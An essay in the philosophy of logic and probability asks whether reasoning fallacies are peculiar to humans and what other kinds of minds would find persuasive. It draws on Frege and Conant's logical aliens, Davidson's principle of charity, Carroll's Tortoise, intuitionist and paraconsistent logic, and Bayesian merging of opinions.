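# Are reasoning fallacies specific to humans, and what would other kinds of mind find persuasive?

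## What a fallacy is and how one could belong to a species

A fallacy is an argument that seems to support its conclusion better than it does. Aristotle wrote the earliest study of fallacies, and courses in critical thinking still teach lists of them, many under Latin names such as *post hoc ergo propter hoc* (B came after A, so A caused B) and *ad hominem* (a claim must be wrong because of who makes it). Humans compiled these lists, mostly with human listeners in mind, so the lists may partly describe how humans in particular go wrong rather than bad reasoning in general. A differently built mind might reject some arguments that fool most humans and be persuaded by others that no human would take seriously.

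To call an argument a fallacy is to make two claims about it, and they need different evidence. One is that the argument fails: its premises support its conclusion less well than they appear to, judged by some norm of reasoning (a standard, such as the rules of logic or of probability, by which an inference counts as good or bad). The other is that the argument looks good to somebody. Only the appearance is plainly a matter of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* draws the line in the same place when it turns to biases, which are systematic departures of judgment from a norm. Biases help to explain why people commit fallacies, but what the mistake consists in is "not a question of psychology". (Philosophers have also imagined "logical aliens", beings that think but reject basic laws of logic. If such beings are possible, the norms need a defence too.)

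Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst leave the appearance out of the definition as subjective, since the same argument would then be a fallacy only for the listeners it fools. Their objection is fair if the aim is to classify arguments, but that variation between listeners is what someone comparing minds wants to study. Govier (1987), in *Four Reasons There Are No Fallacies?*, keeps the appearance in and says that anyone who calls an argument a fallacy is tacitly making an empirical claim, that the mistake is common and that people tend not to notice it. Because this claim is about people, an argument could be a fallacy among humans but a mistake that other reasoners never make.

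### A wet street and an expert's word

A conditional is a statement of the form "if P, then Q". "If it rained, the street is wet" rules out rain with a dry street but allows a wet street without rain. An argument is deductively valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid. Swapping the second premise and the conclusion makes the argument invalid: "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." A fire truck might have hosed the street down instead. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The consequent is the "then" part of the conditional.

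The bad argument appears to succeed because it uses the same sentences as the good one in a different order. In Aristotle's version, people know that a man with a fever is hot and conclude that a man who is hot must have a fever.

And yet anyone who steps out onto a wet street will think that it rained, and will usually be right. Bayes' theorem shows when. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

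P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose it rains on three nights in ten, rain always wets the street, and something else wets it on one dry night in twenty. The street is then wet with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the probability of rain given a wet street is 0.3 ÷ 0.335, or about 90%. In a second town with the same rainfall, the council washes the street on nine dry nights in ten. The street there is wet with probability 0.93, and the probability of rain given a wet street is about 32%, barely above the 30% one would have guessed without looking at the street. The argument is worded identically in both towns. Concluding that it certainly rained is a mistake in either town, but concluding that it probably rained is good reasoning in the first town and bad reasoning in the second.

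A conjunction (A and B) is never more probable than A alone, because every case of A-and-B is also a case of A. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student active in social causes, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, but it can be at most as probable as the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

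An appeal to authority is an informal fallacy, meaning that the fault is not in its logical form. Douglas Walton, a Canadian theorist of argument, described the pattern as follows: E is an expert in a subject and asserts something on the basis of that expertise, so it is true. He attached the questions of whether E is really an expert in that subject and whether E was speaking in a professional capacity. If both answers are yes, the listener has a presumption in favour of the claim, which later information can still overturn. Bayes' theorem measures the strength of that presumption. Suppose a listener thinks a drug is 50% likely to work. A doctor's endorsement raises that to 90% if the doctor would endorse the drug nine times in ten if it worked and one time in ten if it did not. A celebrity's endorsement leaves it at 50% if the celebrity would endorse the drug for the fee whether or not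 it worked.

John Locke's account of the appeal to authority may explain why the celebrity persuades people. Locke, who gave the appeal its Latin name, *ad verecundiam*, in 1690, apparently had social standing in mind rather than expertise. He wrote of "eminency", "dignity" and "breach of modesty", and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests "appeal to modesty" as the better translation, since the listener gives way because contradicting a person of standing would be shameful. The catalogue's single entry therefore covers two kinds of persuasion. Any mind that cannot check everything for itself has a reason to rely on reliable informants, but a mind can be embarrassed into agreeing only if it has something like shame and lives among others with ranks.

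### From Aristotle's thirteen types to Hamblin

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* describes thirteen ways in which a refutation can look sound without being so. Six depend on language, including equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through. A stock example is the argument that death is happiness because both are the end of life, where "end" means finish for death and purpose for happiness. The other seven do not depend on language, and include begging the question, which means assuming what one set out to prove. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 added *post hoc* and generalising from too few cases. Locke contributed the "ad" arguments, such as *ad hominem*, though he described them as ways of prevailing on people and never called them fallacies. By 1961 Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic* listed eighteen informal fallacies.

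Aristotle also tried to explain the appearance, in several different ways. He generally blamed inexperience, comparing inexperienced people to those who see things from a distance. He thought equivocation had a structural cause. There are more things than names, so some names have to stand for several things, which would be true for any speaker with a finite vocabulary. The fallacy of accent, in which a word changes its meaning with its pronunciation, was more likely to mislead readers than listeners because the Greek of his day was written without accents, and marking them would have reduced the problem.

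Francis Bacon came closest to the present question in 1620, when he sorted the sources of false belief into four "idols": those of the tribe (human nature, which he called a false mirror), of the cave (the individual's own make-up and education), of the market place (words) and of the theatre (received philosophies). The idols of the tribe are errors that belong to the species, though Bacon had no second species of reasoner to test this idea on.

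The modern debate starts with *Fallacies* (1970), the first book-length treatment in modern times, by the Australian philosopher and computer scientist Charles Hamblin. He called the typical textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He took the accepted definition of a fallacy to be an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". If "valid" means deductively valid, this definition excludes begging the question, since an argument whose conclusion is among its premises is valid. It also makes every strong argument from evidence a fallacy if it looks like a proof. These problems motivate a looser definition, on which a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is.

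In *Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues*, Gabbay and Woods (2009) describe the traditional view that a fallacy is an error that is attractive, universal and incorrigible. It is attractive in that it does not look like an error, universal in that people in general are disposed to make it, not just the careless, and incorrigible in that people slide back into it after someone has shown them what is wrong. Gabbay and Woods examine eighteen of the usual entries, from *ad hominem* to the gambler's fallacy, and argue that the list does not fit this description, because some entries are not errors and "beings like us" do not usually commit the others.

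Gabbay and Woods argue that every reasoner has limited information, time and computing capacity, and that an individual has much less of each than an institution such as NASA. Individuals therefore set themselves easier goals and take shortcuts, such as generalising from a few cases and relying on other people's assurances. On this account, a generalisation that would be negligent at NASA can be sensible for someone cooking at home. If they are right, whether an inference fails depends partly on who makes it, because the standard it has to meet depends partly on the reasoner's resources.

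### The complaint that real fallacies are rare

A more basic worry is that there may not be much here to explain. Maurice Finocchiaro looked through logic textbooks in the 1980s, found few real examples of fallacies, and concluded that bad arguments may be common but probably don't fall into common types. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) turned this worry into a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined strictly, as an inference that claims certainty, it is clearly wrong, but hardly anyone reasons that way. A looser definition, as a fallible inference, covers plenty of real examples, but many of them are reasonable. For instance, someone who eats wild mushrooms, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushrooms is using *post hoc* reasoning, but sensibly.

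In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Maarten Boudry, the first of the three, describes how his doubts began. He used to ask students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They found them everywhere, but on a second look most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies. When he tried the exercise himself, he found almost none.

Govier had answered Finocchiaro's version decades earlier. She argues that thin examples in textbooks are what one would expect if philosophers are lazy about collecting data. She also grants that someone who seems to affirm the consequent may be inferring the best explanation, as in the wet street example, but says this charitable reading is not always plausible.

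The Fork seems right about the practice of applying Latin fallacy names to newspaper columns. It is a much weaker objection to the question about minds, because an experimenter, unlike a newspaper reader, can fix the norm in advance. The experimenter can ask people whether the conclusion *must* be true, and separately how likely it is, to distinguish the two readings of the wet-street argument. Even so, Boudry and colleagues point out that people answering the Linda question may have been following the conventions of ordinary conversation, under which the probability rule was irrelevant, and that the error seems to disappear in versions with tighter wording.

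### Four answers, and what would tell them apart

For any entry in the catalogue there are four candidate explanations of why people reason that way.

1. *Human construction.* The argument appeals because of how human brains and bodies work. An error is species-specific if it turns up throughout one species for this sort of reason and is absent from differently built minds in the same situation. Locke's appeal to modesty is a candidate. The observation to look for has two parts: people of every culture and schooling fall for the argument, and other minds with the same information and at least as tight a budget of time and memory do not.
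2. *Limits that every reasoner has.* A limited reasoner, meaning any reasoner with finite time, memory and data, would make the error whatever it was made of. Two things would favour this answer. A formal model that assumes nothing about humans beyond such limits should reproduce the error, and the error should shrink as the reasoner gets more time, memory or data.
3. *Learning and surroundings.* The reasoner picked the error up from a language, an education or an environment. In that case it should vary between groups of people, fade with practice and feedback, and appear in other kinds of mind that have had the same upbringing. Aristotle's fallacy of accent looks like this.
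4. *No error.* The argument is as good as it seems, and whoever put it on the list used the wrong norm. Here the thing to check is whether people who reason this way end up with more accurate beliefs than people who refuse to, and whether well-informed reasoners with time to spare carry on doing it.

The gambler's fallacy shows how hard it can be to choose between these answers. A roulette player who has seen a run of red expects black, though earlier spins don't affect the next one. Boudry attributes the mistake to the environment, because casinos produce independent events, whereas natural events cluster and come in streaks. This can't be the full explanation, since someone used to streaks should expect more red after a run of red. The player's expectation fits situations in which outcomes get used up. If you draw several red cards from a pack without putting them back, black is more likely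 next. So the player might have learned the habit from things like cards, where it is correct, and misapplied it to the wheel, which would be a mixture of the last two answers.

The traditional marks of a fallacy, that it is universal and incorrigible, also do not show whether it comes from how humans are built or from limits that any reasoner faces. "Universal" has always meant universal among people, which both explanations predict. Incorrigibility is evidence against a third explanation, that the fallacy is learned, or at least that it is a habit easily unlearned, but it does not help decide between the other two. Distinguishing those requires studying animals or machines.

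A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, most of it written by humans, and usually trained further to answer questions. Unlike a pigeon, which can't learn from text, a language model that affirms the consequent may have copied the mistake from human writing. It may instead have run into a limit that it shares with people, and the mistake alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

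## Whether a mind could follow a different logic

When we call an argument invalid, we apply a norm that might itself be a human habit. If it is, another species could have a logic in which "the street is wet, so it rained" is valid, and neither species would be mistaken. The German mathematician Gottlob Frege considered this possibility in the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), where he argued against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people happen to think. He imagined meeting beings "whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours". Frege wrote that a psychologistic logician could only note that those laws hold for them and ours hold for us, whereas he himself would call their thinking "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

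Frege's example was the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself. Psychologism turns this into a claim about people at a particular time, something like "people in 1893 cannot acknowledge an object as different from itself". But the law isn't about people or times. Frege objected that psychologism confuses being true with being taken to be true. Even if everyone accepted the wet-street argument as a proof, it would still be invalid, because a fire truck could have hosed the street.

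René Descartes had held a religious version of psychologism two and a half centuries earlier. He thought that God could have made contradictory statements true together, and had merely given humans minds that cannot conceive of this. Conant (1991) points out in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* that psychologism keeps this limit on our minds but does not attribute it to God.

### Why "illogical thought" may describe nothing

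Conant reconstructs the argument behind Frege's brief remark about madness as a dispute with an increasingly stubborn psychologistic logician.

Frege asks his opponent who is right when aliens accept inferences that we reject. He doesn't start from the difference between truth and what people take for truth, because his opponent doesn't accept that difference. An opponent who understands the question has admitted a standard that belongs to neither species. The opponent also needs such a standard for his own theory, which he offers as true of humans and aliens alike. If "true" only means "what humans can't help believing", the aliens are free to reject the theory, even as an account of their own minds.

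The opponent can avoid asking who is right and simply list the sentences each species accepts. Frege can then ask whether anything on the aliens' list conflicts with ours. Two judgements conflict when they cannot both be true, which is a logical relation, so an opponent who says yes is relying on the logic he meant to explain away. If he says only that the lists differ, he hasn't identified a disagreement, since two cows can also make different sounds without disagreeing. He then can't show that the aliens think differently from us, or even that they think at all.

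Conant doubts that it means anything to say that illogical thought is impossible. On Frege's account of judgement, we first understand a thought, which includes seeing that either it or its negation is true, and then decide which is true. To judge that there are no illogical thinkers, we would therefore first have to understand what it would mean for some to exist. But the argument against illogical thought worked by showing that the opponent had never given that phrase a sense. The denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless, so if "some beings think illogically" has no content, neither does "no beings think illogically".

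On this account, we only seemed to imagine a possibility, so there was nothing for logic to forbid. Conant finds this idea in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921), and he is equally critical of readers of that book who think the impossibility of illogical thought is a deep truth that language can't express. He replies that a sentence with no sense can't hint at anything.

The last step is the most doubtful one. In a review of *The Logical Alien*, a 2020 collection of essays on Conant's paper, Spinelli traces it to the assumption that to grasp a thought is to grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, did not accept this. He distinguished nonsense, such as "but or home", from absurdity, such as "round square". Nobody can see or picture a round square, but one can wonder whether there are any and explain why there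 aren't. Mathematicians do something similar when they suppose that there is a largest prime number, work out what would follow, and reject the supposition. If Husserl is right, "illogical thought" does describe something, though something impossible. Frege's earlier arguments against psychologism would still hold.

Other critics dispute Conant's account of the history. Conant thinks Frege held two conflicting views of logic. On one, logic makes thinking possible, so nothing could count as entertaining the denial of a basic law. On the other, logic is the most general of the sciences, and its laws are truths that one can judge like any others. Sullivan (2020) criticises this account of how Frege understood the necessity of logic in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, a chapter of the same collection. Wannberg, in another review of *The Logical Alien*, describes the chapter as defending Frege against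 the charge of those tensions, and Spinelli adds that it makes Frege more of a Kantian than people usually think. (Immanuel Kant called the laws of logic the rules without which there is no use of the understanding at all.) Travis argues in *Where Words Fail* that the young Wittgenstein's criticism of Frege's view of logic, which Conant presents sympathetically, fails. A defender of the argument about aliens could concede much of this, since the argument might be good even if Frege never quite held it.

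Sullivan also raised a worry about a different reading of Frege, on which logicians write down the principles already implicit in our practice of proving things. According to Pearson (2011), in *Logic and Intelligibility*, the worry is that an inference would then be valid because we make it, which would be psychologism again, with validity depending on a community instead of a mind. Pearson answers that the principles are part of the practice because they are valid. That seems the right answer for Frege, though it doesn't explain how to find out whether a practice contains an invalid principle.

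### How a thinker can break the rules of thinking

If logic makes thought possible in the strictest sense, nothing counts as thinking unless it obeys the laws of logic. This has the awkward consequence that someone who affirms the consequent would not be reasoning at all, even badly. Some Kant scholars come close to accepting this on his behalf. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, cites Clinton Tolley, for whom the laws separate thought from non-thought, and Tyke Nunez, who regards a logical mistake as an exercise of the understanding but not as a genuine thought. Bruno himself distinguishes occasional mistakes from total violation of the laws, and holds that only total violation is no thought at all.

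Frege can't have held the strict version, at least not consistently, because he also said that the laws of logic prescribe how one *ought* to think, and a law can only prescribe something to someone who is able to break it.

A more recent reading of Frege applies the requirement to the thinker instead of to each thought. To count as judging, an agent has to be sensitive to the basic laws and acknowledge their authority, but need not always obey them. Similarly, a chess player who absent-mindedly slides a bishop along a row is still playing chess, though badly, if she takes the move back when her opponent objects. If she sees nothing wrong with that move or any other, she isn't playing chess. On this reading, logic is constitutive of thinking, meaning there is no thinking without it, but it is also a norm that thinkers can violate.

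Frege's text allows this reading but doesn't require it. He considers the claim that a person who rejected the law of identity would end by giving up judgement altogether, and says he will neither dispute nor endorse it. He also says we can suppose that there are beings who reject the law, but not that they are right to do so.

The reading fits fallacies well. Kant thought that a logical fallacy loses its attraction once someone points it out, and that only the illusions of metaphysics persist. But on the traditional account that Gabbay and Woods describe, people commit fallacies again after being corrected. Under the reading, someone who agrees on Monday that affirming the consequent is a mistake and does it again on Tuesday still counts as a thinker, because they have acknowledged the law they broke. The reading applies less easily to minds that cannot take correction, such as an animal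 without language. It also requires a list of the basic laws, and logicians disagree about what belongs on it.

### Beliefs by our lights

The American philosopher Donald Davidson considered how someone could come to understand a stranger. Suppose you arrive among speakers of an unknown language and notice that a woman utters certain words whenever it rains. You would guess that they mean "it's raining", which assumes that she believes it is raining when it is. The difficulty is that you need some idea of what she believes to work out what her words mean, and the reverse is also true. Davidson's solution is to assume that she is mostly right and mostly consistent, by your own standards, and to work out the meanings from there. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. You can still find her mistaken about particular things later, once enough of her words have settled meanings.

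The principle applies to logical words as well. If you translate a word of hers as "and", she should accept a sentence formed with it just when she accepts both of the sentences it joins. If she regularly seems to accept "P and Q" while denying P, you should suspect your translation. W. V. Quine had made this point before Davidson, but Pearson distinguishes their views. For Quine, a translation on which people affirm contradictions is suspect only because contradictions are obviously false. A translation on which they keep calling red things blue would be suspect for the same reason. Davidson gave logic a larger role, because he thought an interpreter needs a theory of the conditions under which the stranger's sentences are true, and can't build one without finding logical structure in them.

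Davidson concluded that a creature has no beliefs if no one could interpret it as largely rational. This goes beyond the advice about dictionaries, because it is a claim about whether the creature has beliefs, not just about what an interpreter could find out. Simon Blackburn suspected that the argument treats whatever we can't check as meaningless. Pearson defends it as an argument about what having beliefs requires. On this argument, a creature can believe something about the world only if it grasps the difference between how things seem and how they are, and it can come to grasp that difference only by interpreting others who share the world with it. This strong claim about how minds acquire the idea of error may be true, but an intelligent species of solitary animals would be a counterexample.

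The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that charity measures how similar a creature is to us. He argued that when we say someone believes it is raining, we mean roughly that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it's raining". Similarity comes in degrees and depends on who is comparing. The less a creature's inner states combine and cause behaviour as ours do, the less well sentences about what it "believes" fit it. Even if our vocabulary didn't suit the creature, it might still have states that carry information, lead to other states and guide what it does. Two species this different from each other could each decide that the other had no beliefs.

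Stich's reply seems right about the details of human psychology, and it is a good reason not to call a mind irrational just because it is strange. It gives less support to the idea that a mind could be completely illogical. A creature that uses its inner states to find food and avoid predators must mostly move from accurate states to other accurate ones. An interpreter who could see those states would probably find something like good inference among them, even if it were organized oddly.

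### How much logic a mind needs

The requirement that a mind be "largely rational" leaves open how much rationality is enough. An ideal reasoner would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never hold inconsistent beliefs. No finite mind could do this. One general way to test whether a set of sentences is consistent is a truth table, which has a row for each combination of true and false. A hundred independent sentences need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years, and everyone has far more than a hundred beliefs. Quicker methods exist for many particular cases, but no one knows a method that is quick for all of them.

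Christopher Cherniak, another American philosopher, therefore proposed a standard of minimal rationality. To count as having beliefs, an agent has to make some of the sound inferences that are useful and feasible for it, but it doesn't have to make all of them. A creature that stored sentences and never drew a conclusion from any of them would still not have beliefs on this view. It would be a more extreme version of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept its conclusion.

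Cherniak also thought that a mind could count as minimally rational without making any particular inference, as long as it could make enough others. Most people easily infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. A differently built mind might find that step laborious but easily make inferences that humans can only do on paper. It would make different mistakes from ours and be persuaded by different arguments, since an argument can only persuade a mind that can follow it or thinks it has.

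### Logicians who reject a law

Wannberg complains that *The Logical Alien* never tests its argument on real cases, and suggests using radical scientific change, clashes between cultures and psychiatric delusions. People who reject a law of logic that most logicians accept are also real cases.

Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, do not accept the law of excluded middle, which states that for any statement A, either A or not-A. They hold that asserting "A or B" requires a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method that would produce one of them. For example, nobody has proved or refuted the claim that the decimals of π contain a hundred sevens in a row. Classical mathematicians will still assert that such a run either exists or doesn't, but intuitionists will not.

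Mathematicians who follow different logics can find different arguments persuasive. One example is a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is an example. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals (√2)² = 2. Most mathematicians accept this proof. An intuitionist objects that it assumes x is either rational or irrational and doesn't establish which number is the example. The intuitionist will accept the same conclusion from a proof that names the numbers: √2 raised to the power log₂9 is 3.

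Spinelli observes that neither classical logicians nor intuitionists seriously think the other side is failing to think logically. Each can also follow the other's reasoning. An intuitionist won't assert "A or not-A" for every A but can prove that it is never false. Suppose "A or not-A" were false. Then A could not be true, since that would make "A or not-A" true, so we have not-A. But not-A also makes "A or not-A" true, which contradicts the supposition. More generally, in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", classical logicians can prove a sentence exactly when intuitionists can prove its double negation.

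Intuitionists keep the law of non-contradiction, that nothing is both true and false, and Spinelli says that this law seems necessary even to make sense of disagreement. Paraconsistent logicians come closer to Frege's aliens. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Given both A and not-A, one can infer "A or B" from A, for any B, and then infer B from "A or B" and not-A. Paraconsistent logicians reject this result, usually by rejecting the last step, so contradictory beliefs do not commit someone to believing everything.

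Some of them go further and hold that a few contradictions are true. Graham Priest, the best-known defender of this position, gives the example of "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He thinks it is both. In his logic, a sentence can be true, false, or both. If A is both and B is only false, then "A or B" is true because A is true, and not-A is true because A is also false. But B is not true, so the last step of the classical argument, which infers B from these two premises, leads from true premises to an untrue conclusion.

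Priest also answers the worry about disagreement. He holds that rejecting a claim is a different act from accepting its negation, so a person who accepts some contradictions can still reject what someone else asserts. He doesn't accept every contradiction himself, and he agrees with the principle that not every statement is both true and false. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam once proposed this as the one principle that it could never be rational to give up. Conant discusses the proposal as one stage in Putnam's changing views.

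Quine would have objected that such people have changed the subject. On his view, a logician who rejects a law about "or" or "not" means something else by the word, and so hasn't rejected the law the rest of us accept. He may be right, but the two sides still read the same proofs and argue about which ones work. Whether they differ in belief or in meaning, they reason by different rules and still understand each other. Frege's diagnosis of madness therefore can't apply to everyone who rejects a classical law. It could apply only to beings who reject far more than Priest does.

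### Errors that survive translation

The principle of charity makes it difficult to describe a species that always commits the same fallacy. If speakers always inferred P from Q and a sentence we had translated as "if P then Q", a good translator would change the translation to "P if and only if Q", which makes the inference valid. We could call the inference a fallacy only if the speakers reasoned better elsewhere. For example, they might accept "if it rained, the street is wet" and agree that a fire truck can also wet a street. Their word would then mean "if", and if they still concluded the next time they saw a wet street that it must have rained, they would be making a mistake by their own standards.

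Such speakers could make this mistake every wet morning and still pass all the tests above. They acknowledge the law when someone reminds them of the fire truck, most of their beliefs are true, and they reason soundly about many other things. A species that always expected black after a run of red could also pass, as could one that consistently made an error no human has ever made. A being that got everything wrong is much harder to describe, because an error has to be about something, and it takes a good deal of correct reasoning to show what that is.

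## Whether any argument would persuade every mind

A listener can accept the premises of a valid argument and still not draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, described such a listener in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise has Achilles write down three statements adapted from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
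- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept it. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as premise C and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and this becomes premise D. When Achilles warns that "Logic would take you by the throat", the Tortoise has him add the warning as premise E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one.

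Achilles went wrong when he agreed that the argument needed C. Z already follows from A and B. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to conclusions, and another premise can't give it to him. A computer that only stores sentences would have the same trouble. If its memory holds P and "if P then Q", and someone types in "whenever you have both of these, conclude Q", it stores a third sentence but still doesn't conclude Q. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson for logic, that a system needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Fandom's article on the dialogue quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's lesson for people, that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

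According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before. The dialogue is compatible with Frege's view that an argument is valid whether or not anyone accepts it, but it means that a valid argument can't persuade a listener unless the listener draws the inference.

### A mind built to disagree

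In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the more general claim that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would reject it.

He argues partly from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because even a huge number of candidates may not include one that fits. For example, no computer program of any length prints the largest prime number, because there isn't one.

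He also describes how to build the mind. A mind is a physical system, so its assent to an argument must be some physical event. Suppose that event is a transistor outputting +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. Just when the transistor would output +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts instead. Anyone who thinks the argument would still convince this mind has to believe that something nobody put there will stop the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel belongs to minds, not to arguments.

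You could object that a mind believes a conclusion if it still bets on it and plans around it, whatever the voltage of one transistor. The grey man would then have to change the bets and plans as well. He could probably do that for any one argument and leave the rest of the mind alone, which is all Yudkowsky needs to claim that each argument has some possible mind that rejects it. But there may be no mind that rejects every argument, because on Davidson's account and on Cherniak's, a system that never drew a conclusion from anything would have no beliefs.

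The construction also works for bad arguments. An engineer could build a mind that agrees whenever it hears "the moon is round, so you should buy shoes". Any argument would therefore persuade some possible mind.

A mind could also be unable to follow an argument because of how the mind is built. *Are there psychological species?* (Fost, 2014) gives the example of the single-layer perceptron, an early artificial neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a creature with this kind of brain lives among two sorts of berry, each nourishing on its own but poisonous together. It needs to fire only when it sees exactly one sort. For it to fire at either sort alone, both weights must be above the threshold. For it to stay quiet when there are no berries, the threshold must be at least zero. But then the two weights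 add up to more than the threshold, so the creature also fires when it sees both sorts, and eats the poisonous meal. Training can't fix this, but a network with one more layer can learn the rule easily.

### Priors, and when opinions merge

A mind that learns from evidence needs some prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before the evidence comes in. Yudkowsky argues that if you took away everything a mind starts with, you would be left with a rock and not a perfectly open-minded philosopher. On this view, you could not win over a stubborn mind by setting aside all its assumptions and arguing from nothing.

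Suppose someone has two bent coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. She picks one out of sight, tosses it five times and calls out "heads" each time. The hypothesis is that she picked the heads-heavy coin. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

Each "heads" is four times as likely from the heads-heavy coin, so five of them multiply the odds in favor of that coin by 4⁵, or 1024. Four listeners might respond as follows.

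| Listener | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea which coin it is | 1:1 | 1024:1 | 99.9% |
| Strongly doubts the hypothesis | 1:1000 | 1024:1000 | 50.6% |
| Is certain the hypothesis is false | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Has no idea, but is certain she calls every toss wrongly | 1:1 | 1:1024 | 0.1% |

All four have applied the theorem correctly. The doubter only needs more evidence, and another five heads would bring the odds to about 1050:1. The listener with a prior of zero will never change its mind, because zero times any number is zero. The last listener takes each "heads" to mean that the coin landed tails, so calls that persuade others make this one more confident of the opposite.

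In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two minds have seen four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, and both follow Bayes' theorem. It's easy to find priors that give these answers. Suppose the barrel holds twelve balls and nobody puts any back. A mind that started out thinking every mixture of red and white equally likely will arrive at 5/7. A mind that was certain there were six of each will reason that two red and five white balls are left, and arrive at 2/7. The second mind resembles a roulette player who expects black after a run of red, but it may be right about this barrel.

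The usual reassurance about differing priors is a theorem that the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It concerns two agents with different priors who watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' theorem. If the first agent gives a nonzero probability to every event that the second does, the second can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents can be certain of this. The agents then "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes the result as the claim that differences in priors "wash out".

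QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who begins by giving a coin an 11% chance of heads and an optimist who gives it 89%. The coin's true chance is 65%. After 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. They are slower to agree about the whole future. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event in it has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover a coin whose chance is fixed at exactly 65%, since both agents gave that exact value a probability of zero. A different theorem covers this case.)

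The condition is more demanding than it sounds, because the "events" include facts about the entire infinite sequence. Suppose one mind is certain that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 50% and another is certain that it is exactly 60%. Both think any finite run of heads and tails could happen, so neither will ever see anything it had ruled out. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, and they will make different forecasts forever. Weaker kinds of agreement need less. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes many cases in which forecasts of the near future converge at almost all times even though the priors don't meet the condition.

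The theorem is also about forecasts of what the agents observe, and these can merge while the agents still disagree about what produces the observations. In the hidden-coin example, one listener might be 99% sure that the caller is honest and another 99% sure that she reverses every result. Both think the two coins equally likely at first, and then they hear thousands of calls, about 80% of them "heads". An honest caller with the heads-heavy coin and a reversing caller with the other coin would be equally likely to produce these calls, so the listeners can't settle which coin it is without seeing it. They will agree that the next call has about an 80% chance of being "heads", but each will be about 99% sure that the other is wrong about the coin.

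### Minds that have to get by

Grey men and priors of zero are possible, but that says little about the minds that anyone is likely to meet. Most of the minds in Yudkowsky's enormous collection would be useless at everything. Consider only those that can look after themselves in a moderately complicated environment. A creature that believes the ice is thin, believes it will drown if the ice breaks, and concludes that it should walk across won't be around for long. Neither will one that always expects the opposite of what has happened before, and so looks for food wherever it has never found any. (It could defend this policy by its own standards, since a policy that has always failed must be due for a success.)

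We can say that a mind functions, or looks after itself, if it gets what it wants more often than it would by acting at random. The reply would be empty if "looks after itself" just meant "accepts the arguments that we accept", but this definition leaves open which inferences functioning minds make. They would have to infer Q from P and "if P then Q" most of the time when something important depended on it. They would also need to learn from experience that the future often resembles the past.

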